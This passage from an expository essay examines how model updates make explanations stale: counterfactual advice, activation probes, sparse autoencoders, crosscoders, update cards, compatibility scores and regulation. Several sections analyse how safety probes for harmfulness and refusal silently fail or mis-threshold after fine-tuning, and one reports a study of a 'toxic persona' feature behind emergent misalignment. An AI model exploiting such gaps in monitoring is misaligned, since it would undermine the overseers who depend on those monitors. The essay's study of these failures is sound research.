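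It is also unclear how much repairs help someone who has already started to follow the advice. In the two-weight example, the old advice was (0,1.6). If the program estimates û from the model, a first step of length 0.05 adds 0.048 to the first figure and only 0.014 to the second. The weights are equal, so raising either figure helps equally, but the pull back towards (0,1) discourages raising the second any further. An applicant who has spent a year on the second figure may therefore be told to work on the first.

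### Obsolete or less precise?

Ozechi writes that an old explanation "does not become invalid; it becomes less precise". This seems right for the fraud rankings, and for the power plant even "less precise" may be too strong. The description fits less well when an exact list matters. If a lender tells someone the three main reasons for a refusal, a small change in the training data can alter that list. With three of the four methods that Meyer and colleagues tested on loans, fewer than one list in five stayed the same. Most of the old reasons may still affect the new model's decisions, but the lender can no longer present them as the top three.

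Counterfactual advice is meant to get an applicant's score to a fixed threshold, so one update can make it obsolete. The applicant who raised the second figure from 1 to 1.6 improved the new score from 0.3 to 0.48. The advice was still right that increasing the figure would raise the score, but the lender will refuse the loan.

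## What an update does to readings of hidden layers

Feature rankings and advice describe a model in terms of its inputs, and an input such as temperature keeps its meaning after an update. Probes and sparse autoencoders depend on activations, which have no assigned meanings, so an update can change what an activation represents without changing any of the model's answers.

In Network A, the small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, the second hidden unit has a value of 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. A probe can therefore detect "both on" by checking whether the second value is above 0.5. Suppose an update swaps the two hidden units, along with their weights. Every output stays the same, but the probe now reads the unit that counts how many inputs are on, so it wrongly reports "both on" for (1,0) and (0,1). Retraining the probe solves the problem,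 because the information has only moved to the first position.

Suppose the update turns Network A into Network B, which gives the same answers on all four training inputs. In B, both hidden values are 0 for (1,1), just as they are for (0,0), so the layer no longer contains the information any probe would need to detect "both on".

Neuroscientists call changes like these representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), which connects research on brains and artificial networks, defines it as a lasting change in how a network represents a task, without a change in its performance on that task. People who study language models often use the term more loosely, for any lasting change in representation after an update. Tests of a model's answers cannot detect drift in the strict sense.

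### How often probes go stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how well probes still work after routine updates to two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion). The probes tested prompts for four properties: whether the prompt was harmful, whether it contained personal information, whether the situation was high-stakes, and whether it was a request the model should refuse or one that only sounded like it, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

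Duan scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt without it. An AUC of 1 means the probe ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The twelve updates were of two main kinds. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. LoRA is a cheap form of further training. It leaves a table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

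W′ = W + UV

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. Training adjusts only 131,072 weights if *U* has 16 columns and *V* has 16 rows, as in Duan's tests. A developer can compute UV separately each time the model runs or merge it into *W* once. QLoRA trains *U* and *V* on top of a model that is already quantized.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
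|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

A "cell" is one probe on one layer after one update. Duan used six layers and trained each probe five times on different samples, which gives 2,520 cells. The cells come from only 21 updated models, six of which are merged copies of others, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent results would.

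Quantization is meant to preserve what a model does and, as expected, it mostly preserves the activations too. Further training is not meant to do this. LoRA and merged LoRA have nearly identical results because they add the same numbers to the weights, so the results depend on the change in the weights and not on how the developer runs the model.

How well a probe held up depended as much on the property it detected as on the update. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probe relied on. But fine-tuning for safety left the refusal probe fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily ruin the probe for it.

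Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells to find out whether the information had moved or disappeared. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so in most cases the updated model still distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but along a different direction.

Reinforcement learning gave a less reassuring result in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). During a model's training on a coding reward, the score of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Retraining the probe at each stage recovered only about half of the loss, giving a score of 0.792. The paper cautions that these figures don't separate a change of direction from a loss of information.

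Developers can partly predict which probes will fail. Duan trained an algorithm to rank the cells by expected loss, using only facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer, the property and the probe's original accuracy. For a type of update it hadn't seen, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. For a model it hadn't seen, it was only slightly better than the table (0.67 compared with 0.64), but the study had only two models, so the algorithm had just one to learn from.

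### Moving the activations back

If an update has only moved the information, a developer may be able to keep the old probe and move the activations back. This is called realignment. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and fits a table of weights *M* so that

M h_new ≈ h_old

The old probe then receives *M* h_new instead of h_new. For the swapped version of Network A, *M* swaps the two hidden values back. For Network B, no *M* works, because it would have to map the same pair of zeros to two different results. The prompts don't need labels, but the developer needs the old model or a record of its activations.

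Duan tried this on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and it worked in all 111. The test was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70, but many repairs did far better. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan mismatched the pairs of activations, the probes got much worse, so an arbitrary *M* doesn't produce the improvement.

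Similar maps can connect different models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues used a table of weights plus a constant to transfer features, and the weights of whole sparse autoencoders, between language models of different sizes (*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025).

Another option is to prevent the drift, but this can make a model worse at learning. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), image networks learned tasks one after another. Tying a network to its original representation of the first task reduced drift but made the network worse at learning later tasks.

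### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. To raise an alarm, a probe also needs a threshold. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful ones score 5 and 6, and the probe flags anything that scores at least 4. If an update adds 2 to every score, the AUC is still 1, but the probe now flags two of the three harmless prompts.

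Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in publicly released updates to language models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in the old version, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one. The share of harmless prompts that were flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so none of these probes would have counted as stale by Duan's criteria.

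In one comparison, the probe instead raised fewer false alarms after the update, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. A company that counted only complaints from harmless users would have thought the probe had improved.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first half of the study, which mostly compared base models (trained only to predict text) with their chat versions. The other two came from the second half, which mostly compared successive chat versions and training stages. Updates to a finished chat model may be safer, but the two halves also used different prompt formats.

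The threshold is easy to fix. Shire and Kim ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the score that flagged 1% of them. In the first half of the study, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4% of its target. Realignment preserved the AUC but was less reliable at restoring the false-alarm rate. With one way of fitting *M*, the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with another way, in 13. So a probe that passes Duan's test for a successful repair may still need a new threshold.

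### Probes that survive large changes

A change in direction doesn't always harm a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, the developer's chat version and a version trained on 800,000 examples written mostly with the help of a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

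The geometry explains how this can happen. If the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the original separation, or 87% at 30 degrees. If the two groups of prompts were 10 units apart along the probe's direction and each group varied by about 1, they would still be 8.7 units apart after the turn, which is enough to tell them apart easily. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% that the rotation alone would predict. The size of the rotation also didn't predict the change in AUC, so a developer can't judge a probe by measuring the angle.

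Part of the disagreement with Duan may come from the choice of property. Tsatsos used XSTest, the same prompts as Duan's refusal probe, which was the most stable of the four. But this can't be the whole explanation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also used XSTest, and ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC after the researchers trained two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. The details of the training seem to matter, but nobody has yet identified which ones.

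### Probes that use distances

Bakker and Louizos were testing a kind of probe that might not need repair. It represents each prompt by how its activations compare with those of a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors. For each anchor *i*, one computes the angle

s_i = arccos( h · a_i / (‖h‖ ‖a_i‖) )

where *h* holds the prompt's activations, a_i holds the anchor's, and ‖h‖ is the length of *h*. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, however many units the model has. If an update rotated everything together, every angle would stay the same.

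A "local" anchored probe uses the activations of one layer. A "global" one joins the activations of several layers into one long list before computing the angles. The table gives the change in AUC, in points, for half of the updates that the researchers tested:

| Model and update | Training examples | Ordinary probe | Global anchors | Local anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | 256 | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
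| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | 512 | −9.8 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 256 | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | 512 | −5.8 | −1.2 | −7.5 |

Global anchors helped in every case. Local anchors helped the smaller model but made results worse for the larger one in all four of its updates.

The advantage of global anchors may come from using six layers at once, so that a badly disturbed layer counts for less. The comparison included no ordinary probe that read all six layers, so we can't tell how much the anchors themselves contributed. The evidence is against another explanation, that the update rotates the activations of anchors and prompts together and the rotation cancels out. In these tests, the anchors' activations still came from the old model, so they couldn't have rotated along with the prompts. When the researchers recomputed them with the updated model, the worst loss for local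 anchors shrank from 13.0 to 6.7 points, but global anchors became less reliable, and in one case their loss grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

Bakker and Louizos also moved anchored probes between entirely different models. The probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC, on average, in each group of tasks. Some transfers failed. One probe, which predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem correctly, scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which is barely better than guessing. A probe trained directly on that model scored 78.7, so the information was there in a form that the transferred probe couldn't use.

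### Dictionaries after five generations

A probe tests for one property, but a sparse autoencoder has thousands of dictionary entries, and an update might affect each of them. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) followed dictionaries through five consecutive updates. Each new generation of a model trained only on text the previous generation had written. They chose this design because text on the web increasingly comes from language models, and future models may learn from it.

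Any further training changes a model, so the experiment also included a control. A second copy of the original model went through five rounds with the same amount of training, but on fresh text from an existing collection of real data. This control was run for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters.

The models trained on their own output became worse at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Relative to the control, a dictionary trained on the original Pythia also fitted each generation less well than the last. In Gemma, the dictionary for an early layer stayed accurate, the one for a middle layer became somewhat less accurate, and the one for a late layer became much less accurate.

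The researchers then continued training the original dictionaries on each new generation. This removed most of the difference in reconstruction error in both models, including in Gemma's late layer. The difference therefore came mostly from the old dictionaries being out of date, rather than from the new activations being harder to describe with a sparse dictionary.

### The cost of keeping an old dictionary

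Gupte and colleagues analyse this with a linear autoencoder, a simpler tool with no *r* function and no penalty on activity. It keeps *k* directions in the space of activations and rebuilds each activation *h* as *Ph*, where the table *P* keeps the part of *h* along those directions and discards the rest.

Suppose the activations average zero, and let Σ be their covariance, a table that records how much they vary in each direction. The average squared error is the variance that the autoencoder discards:

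error = tr[(I − P)Σ]

Here *I* is the table that leaves *h* unchanged, and tr (the trace) adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. The variance the autoencoder keeps is tr(PΣ).

After update *t*, the activations have a new covariance Σ_t. The best autoencoder for them, P_t, keeps the *k* directions with the most variance. The frozen one, P_0, keeps the directions that were best before. The staleness penalty is the difference between their errors:

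S(t) = tr[(I − P_0)Σ_t] − tr[(I − P_t)Σ_t] = tr[(P_t − P_0)Σ_t]

This quantity is the variance that the best current directions capture minus the variance that the old ones still capture. It can't be negative, because no set of *k* directions captures more variance than P_t does.

Suppose a layer has two units, with a variance of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. The autoencoder can keep only one direction, so it keeps the first and discards a variance of 1. Then an update rotates the whole pattern by 30 degrees. The best direction still captures a variance of 4, but the old one captures 4cos²30° + sin²30° = 3.25, so the penalty for keeping it is 0.75. For a rotation by any angle θ, the penalty is 3sin²θ, which is 0.09 at 10 degrees and 3 at 90.

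With more dimensions, there are several angles between the old and new sets of directions. If *s* is the sum of their squared sines, then

(λ_k − λ_(k+1)) × s ≤ S(t) ≤ (λ_1 − λ_d) × s

where λ_1 to λ_d are the new variances along the *d* main directions, from largest to smallest. Small rotations therefore cost little, and the cost depends on how much more variance the best directions hold than the others.

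An autoencoder's error can grow even when the autoencoder isn't stale. If the two variances in the example doubled to 8 and 2 without any rotation, the error would double from 1 to 2, but the old direction would still be the best one, so the penalty would be zero. Measuring the penalty requires fitting a new autoencoder and comparing its error with the old one's. In Gupte and colleagues' experiment, adaptation shrinks the gap between each model and its control by the difference between their two penalties, at least in the linear case. Adaptation removed most of the gap, so staleness seems to have caused most of it.

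### Why an adapted dictionary may need new labels

Restoring the reconstruction doesn't necessarily restore the meaning of individual entries. Let the columns of *W* be the directions that the autoencoder keeps, at right angles to each other and of length 1. Then P = WWᵀ, where Wᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns exchanged, and the entries have the values z = Wᵀh. Now rotate the directions among themselves with a rotation *Q*:

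W′ = WQ, so W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The rotation cancels out, so the new directions rebuild every activation exactly as before. But the entries now have the values z′ = Qᵀz.

Suppose the first entry responded to French and the second to legal text. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the first entry responds equally to both, and anyone who relies on its old label will mistake an English contract for French. A probe that uses both entries can undo the rotation, so it loses no information. But the reconstruction error does not show that the labels have become wrong.

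The results for Pythia fit this account. Gupte and colleagues trained probes to recognise properties such as a text's language or a person's profession from the dictionary entries. After adaptation, probes that used all the entries did about as well as on the control, but probes restricted to the best one, two or five entries still did worse, and those with one entry did worst. The information was still in the dictionary but had spread over more entries.

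Gemma didn't show the same lasting loss, and other tests of its entries gave mixed results. This is compatible with the argument, which is only that meanings can change unnoticed. A real sparse autoencoder is also less free to rotate than a linear one, because its training limits activity and mixed entries are usually active more often. The researchers trained each line of models only once, so chance may explain some of the difference between Pythia and Gemma.

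### Dictionaries that transfer from base to chat models

Five rounds of training only on a model's own output is a harsh test. Dictionaries from a base model often still work well after the ordinary training that turns it into a chat model. Tsatsos describes an experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced the activations of the Mistral-7B chat model with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. A dictionary trained on the base model preserved 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. The same approach failed on the first version of Gemma 2B.

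The deepest layers are again the most vulnerable. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. At every layer except the deepest, dictionaries from the base version worked about as well in the chat version as new ones did.

Dictionaries also seem to keep working after some reinforcement learning. *SAEPO* (2026) gave a small Qwen model the same mathematics and code before and after such training. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. However, a feature could stay in the top 1,000 while responding to different words.

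Galichin and colleagues, whose work Tsatsos also summarises, found something similar in several families of base and chat models. The old dictionaries' reconstructions were only 7 to 8% worse, and the features remained relevant but were active in different patterns. The good transfer results therefore support reusing a dictionary to rebuild activations more strongly than reusing its labels.

It is not known how far these findings apply to the largest commercial models. Duan and Gupte and colleagues updated models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in Tsatsos's study has 32 billion. All of these models are open. Such studies require activations from both the old and new versions, and for a closed model, usually only the developer has either.

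## Keeping explanations matched to the current model

People who use a model every day form their own explanation of how it behaves, and an update can make that explanation outdated too. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose system predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will soon return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so her decisions may get worse even though the model is more accurate.

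### What an update costs the people who use a model

Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game in which paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker could also press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on objects that were both blue and square.

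After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and workers did better than they would have without an update. In another group, Marvin also began to fail on objects it used to get right. These workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its errors again.

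The payoffs help explain this. A worker who knows Marvin's errors perfectly earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object before the update and could earn 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents after it. A worker who keeps using the old rule after the first kind of update still earns 3.2 cents. In the extreme case where all of the updated Marvin's errors fall on objects for which the worker trusts its recommendation, the old rule earns only 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. The update can therefore raise earnings by at most 0.2 cents per object, but it can reduce them by 3 cents if the worker keeps using the old rule.

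Workers in the game were penalized heavily for a wrong acceptance and saw the result of each choice immediately, so the size of the effect won't carry over directly to a hospital. A doctor who learns only weeks later whether a patient came back would presumably take longer to notice a change.

Hatherley argues that update opacity, the inability to say why two versions of a model answer differently, prolongs this period of relearning. It also makes disagreements harder to resolve. A doctor whose judgement conflicts with a model's already has to decide how much weight to give the model. After an update, the doctor may also have to choose between the model's old answer and its new one. A tired doctor may defer to the system or assume that the newest version is the best.

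Hatherley gives two answers to the objection that doctors should defer to the new version if tests show it is more reliable. First, reliability depends on which group is measured. A model might beat doctors across the whole population but not for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Second, patients are affected by how the doctor and the model perform together, and in Marvin's case the more accurate model made their joint performance worse.

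An ordinary explanation describes a single version of a model. A doctor who gets a new list of important inputs after every update still has to work out why it differs from the previous list, and both lists are approximate.

Human colleagues and clinical guidelines also change without explanation, as we saw. Hatherley also points out that people are prone to automation bias, letting an automated answer replace their own search for information. This seems a better reason for treating models differently than the fact that colleagues can answer questions, since colleagues' answers may be wrong. The comparison with guidelines also suggests what users of a model are missing, since guidelines are dated and a doctor can compare the old and new editions.

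### Explaining why two versions differ

Hatherley proposes *bi-factual* explanations as one remedy. These compare two events that both happened, unlike counterfactual explanations. For example, one might show why the current version of a model gave one diagnosis to a patient when an earlier version gave a different diagnosis to a similar patient.

Last year the pneumonia formula gave a 60-year-old with a temperature of 39 and an oxygen reading of 92 a score of 6. This was above the threshold of 5, so the program reported pneumonia. An update then lowered the oxygen multiplier from 0.5 to 0.3. This year a patient with the same age and temperature but an oxygen reading of 93 scores 4.5, which is below the threshold.

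The old formula would have given this year's patient 5.5, so 0.5 of the 1.5-point drop comes from the difference between the patients and 1.0 from the update. But we could also start with last year's patient, who would score 4.8 under the new formula. Then 1.2 points come from the update and 0.3 from the difference between the patients. Both calculations are correct, and we could average them. In a deep network the two results can differ by much more, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

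This method needs a working copy of the old version. It also shows what changed but not which training records lowered the oxygen multiplier. Hatherley expects bi-factual explanations of complex models to share the weaknesses of other after-the-fact explanations. They would only approximate the change, might make users overconfident, and would give busy people more to read.

### Telling users what changed

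A developer could instead send users a short report after each update. Hatherley calls these reports update cards and suggests they cover accuracy, changes in the training population, known biases and the kinds of cases the model now fails on. A card might also describe the model's general tendencies, such as whether it diagnoses a condition more readily than before.

Developers often neglect to revise their documentation, and frequent model updates make the job harder. A coding model that gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's sometimes does, would need about 1,750 model cards a year. Software could write that many, but nobody would read them all.

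Hatherley also doubts that a card would help with a particular decision, since it describes the model in general and not its reasoning. This seems too pessimistic. In the hospital example, the doctor needs to know that the new version makes more errors on elderly patients, and a card could state this in one sentence. It is harder to find out which groups of patients need a warning. A developer who never compared results by age would not know to include this one.

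### Keeping the old version's correct answers

Developers can also try to make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility score of an update as

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 930. The new version gets 60 of the original 900 wrong, so it is still right on 840 of them, and the score is 840/900 = 0.93.

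A score of 0.93 is close to the lowest possible, though it sounds high. The new version makes 70 errors. If all 70 fell on the 900 cases that the old version got right, the score would be 830/900 = 0.92. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, we would expect the new version to be right on 93% of those 900 cases, just as it is on 93% of all cases. The score is therefore no evidence that the update preserved what users had learned. Compatibility scores mean little unless compared with the new version's accuracy.

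Ordinary training does nothing to raise the score, because the loss doesn't depend on what the earlier version got right. For each of three tasks, Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases.

| Model | Task | AUC, old | AUC, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
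| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

In the worst case, the new model got 60% of the old model's correct answers wrong, although it ranked patients better. A coin toss would have gotten only half of them wrong. This is possibly because the cutoff between "will die" and "will survive" moved, which AUC doesn't measure. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a much bigger change than most routine updates.

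To raise the score, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

With λ = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as any other error. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. Another method tested was training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this pushes it to copy the old model's mistakes as well.

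A developer with few users could aim for a less demanding standard that the paper calls *local* compatibility. The new version only has to keep the correct answers on cases where a particular user trusts the model. The doctor's update would fail because of its errors on elderly patients, regardless of how it performed on the young patients for whom she already ignored the model.

Both forms of compatibility require someone to know the right answers. Hatherley points out that medicine has no universally accepted definition of sepsis or test for it, so nobody could be sure which of an old model's sepsis diagnoses a new one should keep. Concept drift causes a similar problem. If a new strain of pneumonia does not lower patients' oxygen, some answers that were correct last year will now be wrong, and a developer who measures compatibility on last year's records will preserve those outdated answers.

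A perfect compatibility score also doesn't guarantee that old explanations still hold. Networks A and B are both correct on all four training inputs, so updating from A to B scores 1 on those inputs. But the update changes what both hidden units compute and makes some counterfactual explanations false.

### Comparing the hidden layers of two versions

Model diffing looks for such changes inside the network. The simplest method is to run the same text through both versions and subtract the activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this for language models given extra training on one narrow subject. The differences on the first few tokens of unrelated text were enough to reveal the subject. Adding these differences to a model's activations made it write text similar to the new training data. Mixing ordinary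 text into the training data largely removed the trace, so the method may reveal less about a broad update.

A sparse autoencoder can show which features became more active after an update. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after narrow training that led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They found several features linked to the change, and one they called a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the retrained model reduced them. This is good evidence of how the update changed the model's behaviour because the researchers intervened on the feature rather than only observing it.

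But a dictionary trained on one version may fit the other badly. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2024, learns one dictionary for both versions at once. Each entry has a single strength but a separate direction in each version:

f_i = r(e_i,old · h_old + e_i,new · h_new + b_i)

ĥ_old = c_old + Σ f_i d_i,old

ĥ_new = c_new + Σ f_i d_i,new

The original loss adds the errors in reconstructing both sets of activations to a penalty of λ Σ f_i (‖d_i,old‖ + ‖d_i,new‖). The symbols have the same meanings as for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

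Suppose an update swaps the hidden units of Network A. An entry for "both inputs on" can point along the second unit in the old version and the first unit in the new one, so its label stays correct. If an entry's directions in the two versions have about the same length, both versions use the feature. If its direction in the old version has zero length, the feature seems to be new.

That last inference can be wrong. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the penalty makes the crosscoder underestimate feature strengths, by λ/2 in the simplest case. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a feature has strength 1 in the new version but 0.1 or less in the old one. The feature then disappears from the old version's side of the dictionary, and the researcher concludes that the update created it.

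The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a shared feature into two entries, one for each version. The penalty is λf(‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖) for one shared entry and λf‖d_old‖ + λf‖d_new‖ for two separate entries, which is the same amount. When the feature is split, each entry looks as if it belongs to only one version.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found both errors in 2025 when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They reduced the errors by limiting how many entries could be active instead of penalising their strength. Under this limit, splitting a feature uses two of the allowed active entries instead of one. The improved crosscoder found features specific to the chat version, including one for false information, one for personal questions and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

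Developers can use a list of new features to decide where to look, but even a good list doesn't explain to an applicant why their score fell. Like other dictionary methods, a crosscoder also misses whatever its reconstruction leaves out, and training one requires access to both versions' activations.

### Re-testing explanations and archiving versions

A less ambitious approach is to check old explanations after each update and replace those that fail. A developer could store a sample of cases with their explanations and run the fidelity test described earlier, which replaces the inputs each explanation lists and measures how much the new model's output changes.

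A sample of a few hundred explanations can be enough. If a share *p* of all explanations has gone stale, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So if 300 explanations all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of similar explanations would fail. This result applies only to the kinds of case in the sample, and an explanation that was poor before the update can still pass.

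Duan recommends re-testing activation probes after every round of fine-tuning, and using predictions of failure to decide which to check first. Probes that failed after one kind of fine-tuning often failed after another. Of those that lost at least 0.05 in AUC after either LoRA or QLoRA, about three quarters did so after both, so a developer's record of past failures is a useful guide to which probes to check first. Some stale probes need only a realignment of the activations, and outdated advice to applicants can also be repaired without starting again.

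Re-testing keeps explanations current, but a customer may also ask about an old decision. To explain it, the lender has to keep the version of the model that made it. The lender should archive the weights, the approval threshold, the customer's inputs and any text the system added to them. If the system makes random choices, the lender should also archive the settings that reproduce them.

Developers usually have enough storage to keep every version of a model. The deep pneumonia network's 10,601 parameters take up about 42 kilobytes. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so saving a new version every five hours would take about 25 terabytes a year. Developers who train only a small set of added weights can store just those weights for each version.

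A model that changes after every case is harder to handle. The lender could keep the starting weights and a list of all the records in order, then repeat the training up to the day of the decision. The order matters because the lender's two branches ended up with different weights after training on the same two records. But the lender would have to keep other customers' records, which privacy rules may not allow. With large networks, small differences in how computers round numbers can also make the repeated training produce different weights.

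The lender can use the archived version to explain why it refused a customer last year. But advice on what the customer should do now has to be based on the current version, because the lender will use that one to assess the next application. The lender may therefore have to give the same person two explanations, each based on a different version.

### Approving changes in advance

Freezing a model avoids all this, but a regulator can also allow certain changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how this works for medical devices in the United States. A manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission for each one.

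The FDA's 2024 text of the guidance divides a plan into three parts. For the pneumonia model they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, for example retraining the model every three months on recent patients with the same three inputs.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
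3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, such as worse results for elderly patients, and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Adding blood pressure as a fourth input later would fall outside the manufacturer's plan. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) notes that such changes need a new submission. Plans also state whether updates happen automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital gets the same update. If updates differ, users may need to know which version they have.

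The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and the protocol's main headings are data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, not renewing explanations. The closest thing to an update card is in slides on the proposed guidance, where the FDA recommended that manufacturers update the labelling to tell users about changes that affect how they use the device. A manufacturer could go further and require a minimum compatibility score or a test of old explanations before releasing an update.

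### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. These include credit scoring of individuals, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Act addresses systems that keep learning after release in several places.

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn. In these loops, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, as with the lender that never sees repayments from the people it refuses. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives continued learning as a reason to monitor systems after release.

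Article 43, as adopted in 2024, resembles the FDA's approach. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 13 of the 2024 text also requires the instructions for use to describe these planned changes. A hospital can learn from the instructions how its model may change, but not why a particular patient's diagnosis changed.

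*Article 86*, on the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, as data-protection law did in the Austrian credit dispute.

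None of these provisions requires a new explanation just because the model has changed. Article 86 doesn't mention updates. Since it concerns the decision *taken*, it most naturally means that the explanation should describe the version used for that decision. A lender that had overwritten that version would find it hard to comply. If the lender later refused the customer using the updated model, that would be a new decision, which could give the customer a new right to an explanation.

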